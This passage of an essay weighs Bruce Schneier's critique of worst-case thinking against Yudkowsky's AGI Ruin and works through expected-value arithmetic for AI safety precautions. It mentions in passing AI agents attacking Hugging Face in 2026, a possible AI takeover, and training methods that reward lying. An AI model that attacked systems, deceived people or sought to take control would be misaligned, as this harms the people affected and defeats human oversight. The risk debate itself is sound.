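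Payment fraud therefore supports optimism about AI only where similar limits apply. Those limits applied reasonably well to the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026, since people discovered the attack and could respond to it. But nobody could reimburse humanity after a successful takeover, and a more capable system might do far more damage before anyone noticed. A critic who thinks the limits will disappear needs to explain when and why, which requires a view about future AI as well as skill at finding flaws.

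### Schneier on worst cases

In *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010), Schneier strongly opposed using the security mindset to imagine the worst possible outcome and then act as if it were certain. He described a conference panel where security leaders named their nightmare scenarios, mostly large attacks on things like the power grid. His own nightmare was that people would keep talking about such scenarios.

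He argued that worst-case thinking ignores the benefits of whatever people fear, and makes anyone who supports the feared thing prove that a disaster is impossible. It can also justify opposite policies. A new nuclear power plant might melt down, but without it society might run short of power and collapse. Finally, he objected that worst-case thinking replaces what people know with what they can imagine. All four objections apply to a critic who moves directly from "I can see how this would fail" to "this will kill us".

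Schneier also wrote that people who propose a change should have to justify it. AI companies are proposing an enormous change, so under his own rule they have to give good reasons to think the benefits are worth the risk, though they don't have to prove that disaster is impossible.

Several of his readers defended worst-case thinking. One pointed out that we have no reliable probabilities for nearly unique events, and that invented ones can be worse than admitting ignorance. This reader cited the elegant mathematics banks used to price mortgage investments before the financial crisis. Another thought the oil spill then spreading through the Gulf of Mexico showed what happens when an industry dismisses a disaster as unthinkable.

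A third reader discussed the volcanic ash that had recently grounded flights in Europe. Schneier had weighed the risk of crashes against the risk that organs for transplant wouldn't arrive. The reader thought the worst case was damage to the whole fleet, which could disrupt flights for months or years. An airline can repair one plane while the others keep flying, but it can't easily recover if they all need repairs at once.

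The case for treating AI differently rests on a harm from which nobody could recover. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky was willing to suppose that people could solve alignment with 100 years and unlimited retries, but he thought they would get neither.

If he is right about the retries, people should take precautions even when the probability of catastrophe is low. Irreversibility makes a mistake more harmful, but doesn't make it more likely. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and reduces the chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It is worth buying if the disaster would do more than $200 billion of damage, and human extinction would be far worse than that. The buyer can still think there is a 99% chance that no disaster would happen without the measure.

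Even when a possible disaster would be enormous, people have to ask whether spending money on precautions would reduce the danger, and what else they could do with the money. Another of Schneier's readers observed that a comet hitting North America would do so much damage that almost any probability of it could seem to justify the spending.

Schneier didn't reach Yudkowsky's conclusion about AI. In 2023 he signed a public statement calling for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. He then wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he didn't think AI could cause human extinction. He considered AI a serious risk but no reason to panic, and expected people to see new security risks coming long before they arrived.

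Schneier and Yudkowsky therefore disagree largely about whether people will have time to respond. The incidents of 2026 give each of them some support. They were warnings that people survived, which supports Schneier, but Anthropic's testing had missed some of the failures before release, which supports Yudkowsky. If both men have the security mindset, it can't guarantee a correct forecast.

### What to do with an unexplained judgment

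In *Comment on Eliezer Yudkowsky's AGI Ruin*, Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, described Yudkowsky's job as something like "AI redteamer", someone who looks for the most likely ways that AI systems will fail. Ladish thought Yudkowsky might be wrong about some of these failures, but he said developers should take them seriously and build very carefully. They can follow this advice without adopting Yudkowsky's probability of catastrophe.

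A listener can begin by asking such a critic which of the five steps they are worried about. A critic who says "this is doomed" may mean "this training method rewards lying" or "no company will fix this in time", and different evidence bears on each. The listener should then ask for specific flaws and check them by proof or experiment where possible. If the critic has rejected ten proposals for the same reason, the listener should treat that reason as one claim to investigate rather than ten.

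Critics may be unable to explain some of their judgment. One participant in the 2026 discussion assumed that Yudkowsky had more detailed intuitions behind his pessimism about every technical approach, but couldn't tell what they were, and thought this made it harder for MIRI to win over technical experts. A listener can still give such intuitions some weight, based on how often the critic's similar hunches have been right. But critics have hardly any such record for forecasts about superhuman AI, and they have had little of the feedback that usually makes intuition reliable.

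A critic's hunch about a single proposal might deserve some weight. Suppose a listener thinks there is an 80% chance that a proposal is flawed, and the critic's past hunches justify tripling the odds. The chance of a flaw rises to 92%. If the other four steps have the probabilities in the first example above, the chance that the proposal leads to catastrophe rises only from 8.4% to 9.7%.

The same hunch could matter much more to a developer choosing between two proposals that seem equally good and cost the same. The developer loses nothing by taking the one that doesn't worry the critic. If the only alternative to the proposal that worries the critic is to abandon a billion-dollar project, the developer has good reason to first spend a few million dollars finding out what the critic has noticed.
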